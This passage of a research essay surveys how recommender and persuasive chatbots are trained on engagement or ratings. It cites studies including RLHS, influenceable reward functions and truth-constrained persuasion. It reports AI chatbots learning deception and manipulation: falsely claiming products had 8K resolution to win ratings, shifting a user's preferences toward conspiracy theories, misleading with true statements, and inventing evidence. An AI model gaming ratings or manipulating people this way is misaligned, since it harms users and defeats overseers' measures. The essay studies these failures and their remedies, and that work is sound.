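People can also choose things they don't want without anyone misleading them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away.

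Their model divides the user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user looks at one item after another, each time giving up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. While the reflective self is still interested, an item is worth $v$ to it on average, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. But each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item whether or not the reflective self has had enough.

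A visit therefore has two parts. The reflective self first enjoys $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and the impulsive self then adds $p/(1-p)$ items that bring no benefit. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give:

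| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| More compulsive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |

A platform that counts only views cannot tell the second row from the third, although the user gains in one and loses in the other. If the platform makes the content more compulsive than in the last row, the user abruptly quits. In this model, the platform is trying to make its users happy and harms them only because it assumes that more viewing means more happiness.

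Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more compulsive, which can benefit people up to a point. Suppose that $v = 2 + 2p$ and the other numbers stay the same. The net benefit is highest at $p = 0.5$, where the user views three items and gains 3. Viewing is highest at about $p = 0.84$, where the user views more than seven items and gains nothing.

The model is theoretical, and giving priority to the reflective self's preferences is a moral assumption. The model also describes a series of small choices, whereas subscribing is a single decision that a visitor can take time to consider. The model fits the newspaper case better if the chatbot offers a one-click purchase during the chat, or is rewarded for keeping visitors talking.

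### What Twitter promoted and what its users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The platform ranked tweets by predicting whether each user would reply, repost, linger or otherwise engage. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that this ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then judged the tweets from both sets, mixed in random order.

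Compared with the recent tweets, the tweets promoted by the ranking had angrier authors (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations each). Readers said these tweets left them with a worse view of their opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had found that its engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like those shown, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the most recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets alone, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. So what users did and what they said they wanted conflicted mainly over politics, a narrower finding than the common complaint that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want.

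Milli and colleagues then built a third set from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they judged. These were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter chose. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people hearing mostly from those who already agree with them.

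The small pool of tweets may exaggerate this drawback. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. Many tweets also tied, since users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. That version works because the researchers added a value of their own, which did not come from users' clicks or survey answers.

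Measures of what people do and what they say they want can also improve together. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), adding answers from satisfaction questionnaires to a video recommender's training increased both reported satisfaction and watch time in a live test.

### When the model can change what people want

Researchers studying Twitter's ranking of tweets could ask users what they wanted. A persuasive chatbot is meant to change what people want, so the newspaper also has to decide whether to count what a visitor wanted before the chat or what she wanted after it.

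Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which a person's standards of judgement can change, and the AI can change them. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates this at first and scores it −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further exposure +100. If the system earns whatever score Bob gives at the time, showing him conspiracy theories $n$ times earns

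$$-100 + 100\,(n-1).$$

Doing nothing gives zero reward, so the system's total reward from converting Bob equals that of doing nothing after two exposures and exceeds it from the third onwards. A system that plans only one or two steps ahead therefore gains nothing by converting him. But short planning horizons favour clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people in ways they would object to.

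They also compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. Five of them show the difficulty:

- **The person at the start.** This respects Bob's original wishes, but it can also hold people to views they would have outgrown. It can even make them miserable. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system pushes him into a life that he then dislikes.
- **The person at each moment.** This is the rule that converts Bob.
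- **The person at the end.** Hindsight usually improves people's judgement, but this rule ignores every earlier objection and gives the system free rein to change them.
- **The person they would have become without the system.** This limits some unwanted influence, but it gives up on helping people to become wiser than they would have been anyway.
- **Every version of the person that the system could bring about.** Each version must consider the result at least as good as having no system. This is the safest rule, but often the only thing it allows the system to do is nothing.

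Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in these toy examples, so the examples can't tell us how often real systems face such incentives. But they do show that more data on behaviour would not settle whether Bob's choices reveal what he wanted, because his final choices would be consistent with his final preferences.

If the newspaper counted only the views a sceptic held before the chat, it would rule out honest persuasion, but counting only her views afterwards would permit manipulation. An AI's effects on opinions also mostly fade within months, so by the sixth monthly bill she may be closer to her original scepticism than to the enthusiasm she felt when she signed up.

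### Asking people after they see the consequences

A visitor who rates a sales chat as soon as it ends is partly predicting how her purchase will turn out. The chatbot can raise that prediction by making the product sound better than it is. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating only after the evaluator has seen the consequences. They call this hindsight feedback, and they simulate the consequences so that nobody has to live through a bad purchase. Their shopping experiment trained small Llama models as follows:

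1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. It asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model acting as a world model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The evaluator, also a language model, compares two such conversations with their outcomes in view and picks the better service. These choices train the chatbot in the usual way.

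Even if they are inaccurate, the simulated consequences remove the incentive to deceive as long as the chatbot's words cannot affect them. The developer can ensure this by not showing the conversation to the world model. The chatbot can still claim that a television has 8K resolution, but the claim no longer changes what the customer finds on opening the box. An inaccurate simulation could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice by mistake.

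Liang and colleagues scored each outcome on what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television was $400 scores 0.8.

When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, it said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the researchers trained a chatbot on hindsight feedback instead, ratings and utility rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions met the requirement.

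The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with about half using each. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy a product and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | True utility | Regret (product returned) |
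|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People who used the chatbot trained without hindsight returned the product almost three times as often as people who used the one trained with it. A survey at the end of the chat would have found no meaningful difference between the two chatbots. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the chatbot trained with hindsight.

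The experiment is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a great deal, but it was a favourable test. Participants spent no money, read replies generated in advance and saw only ten shopping scenarios. Language models supplied all the training feedback. The outcome also depended almost entirely on one requirement, whereas a newspaper can disappoint its readers for reasons nobody anticipated.

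The chatbot also couldn't change what participants wanted, because the researchers had assigned the requirements. A real chatbot might convince a visitor that she never cared about the crossword, and she might then rate the chatbot highly even after discovering that there isn't one. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to relying on the person's judgment at the end. Hindsight feedback protects people from false expectations much better than from having their tastes changed.

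### Returns, cancellations and regret

Customers give real hindsight feedback when they return a product, cancel a subscription or tell the seller they regret buying. How informative each signal is depends on what the customer has learned by then and how easy it is to return, cancel or complain.

Airbnb has used cancellations in this way for years. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) describes a search ranking model trained to predict bookings that nobody cancels before check-in. An uncancelled booking is a better measure of success than a booking alone, but the guest has not yet seen the home, and when a booking is cancelled, the host may have cancelled it. *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* (2025) adds a prediction of whether the guest will need customer support, which could capture problems that cancellations miss.

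Customers usually return a product after seeing it, so a return is stronger evidence of disappointment, though people also return things that were the wrong size. Cancelling a subscription takes effort, and Einav and colleagues found that many people keep paying out of inertia. A survey can reach those people only if they answer, and their answers, like stated intentions, don't commit them to anything.

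Some people who regret subscribing never get around to cancelling, so a reward based on cancellations can favour a misleading pitch. Suppose a newspaper tries two pitches on 1,000 visitors each. The honest pitch sells 20 subscriptions, and 2 of the buyers regret it. The misleading pitch sells 26, and 10 regret it. The honest pitch produces more satisfied subscribers, 18 against 16. But if only half of the people with regrets cancel, the newspaper keeps 19 subscribers from the honest pitch and 21 from the misleading one. The honest pitch keeps more subscribers only if more than three quarters of the people with regrets cancel.

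The newspaper could correct for this by subtracting two subscriptions for every cancellation, which restores the true figures of 18 and 16, but it must know what share of unhappy customers cancel. If the chatbot also handles cancellations and learns to make them harder, that share falls and the correction becomes too small.

All three signals come only from people who bought something. If the chatbot talks a visitor out of a subscription she would have loved, she has nothing to return. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret more broadly, as what the user lost by following a recommendation. This can include a good option the user passed up, but somebody has to estimate how that option would have turned out. The paper notes that only a few studies of recommender systems look at regret from the user's side.

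Studies that train a persuasive model on returns or later regret seem to be rare, if any exist. The closest recent work, *Selling in the Wild* (2026), uses such outcomes to check a model after training. It describes Javo, a sales agent trained on transcripts of real commercial conversations and tested in randomised experiments on live websites. It also examines whether any gains come without more returns, cancellations, unsupported claims or complaints. A company can use such a check to avoid releasing a harmful agent, but the check does not train the agent to behave better.

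### Requiring the model to be accurate

A developer can also restrict how the model may persuade, whatever the reward. The most obvious restriction is to require that its claims be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that audiences could barely detect false claims, and they conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on audiences.

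Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a very simple version of this restriction. Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. In one experiment the model was free to lie. In another, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. These are the changes in belief on a 100-point scale:

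| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by over 60%, with no significant loss in its ability to debunk them. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The two rows come from separately recruited groups, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

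Part of the effect came from the model failing to promote a theory when told to. This happened in about 15% of those conversations, and the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading with true statements, for example by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a false connection. Even in the experiment where the model could lie, the most accurate quarter of its conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by 11.5 points.

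An accuracy rule would therefore stop the newspaper's chatbot from inventing a crossword, but it would still let the chatbot describe the introductory price at length and never mention the renewal price. The rule may also have less effect in sales than it did with the conspiracy theories, about nine in ten of which were false, so the facts were usually against the model. "This newspaper is worth $10 a month" is mostly a matter of taste, and a chatbot can find plenty of true statements to support it.

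The restriction in this experiment was also only an instruction. If a developer then trained the model with a reward for persuasion, it could learn to ignore the instruction, or to mislead more skilfully with true statements. Newer models differ greatly in how readily they make false claims. When Costello and colleagues gave four of them permission to invent evidence, the share of false claims in arguments for conspiracy theories was 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 82.1% for Grok 4, 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.6% for GPT-5.2. In most of the conversations where GPT-5.2 was supposed to promote the theories, it argued against them, and it lowered belief in them by 14 points.

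### Who may hold conversations labelled with outcomes

Another safeguard is to limit who can obtain the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, does not allow transcripts from its persuasion experiments to be shared with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that transcripts often contain personal data, and that transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes could be used to train persuasive models. They published the data needed to reproduce the results of their comparison of AI with expert humans, including measurements taken from the conversations, but only 24 example transcripts.

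The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the second concern is justified, since their reward model learned from this kind of labelled conversation. Publishing the outcomes without the text prevents such training and still lets others check the statistics. But without the text, outside researchers cannot recheck the factual claims or use the conversations to build tools that detect manipulation.

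Other researchers have been more open. Costello and colleagues put their conversations online for anyone to browse. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a plan to release persuasion data in batches of 20% while monitoring how persuasive the models submitted to its public test become. The researchers can then stop if they see a dangerous jump in persuasiveness, though they cannot take back data already released.

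Research policies of this kind don't apply to a company that sells through its own chatbot. Each time a visitor to the newspaper's site finishes a chat and then pays or leaves, the newspaper gains another conversation labelled with its outcome.
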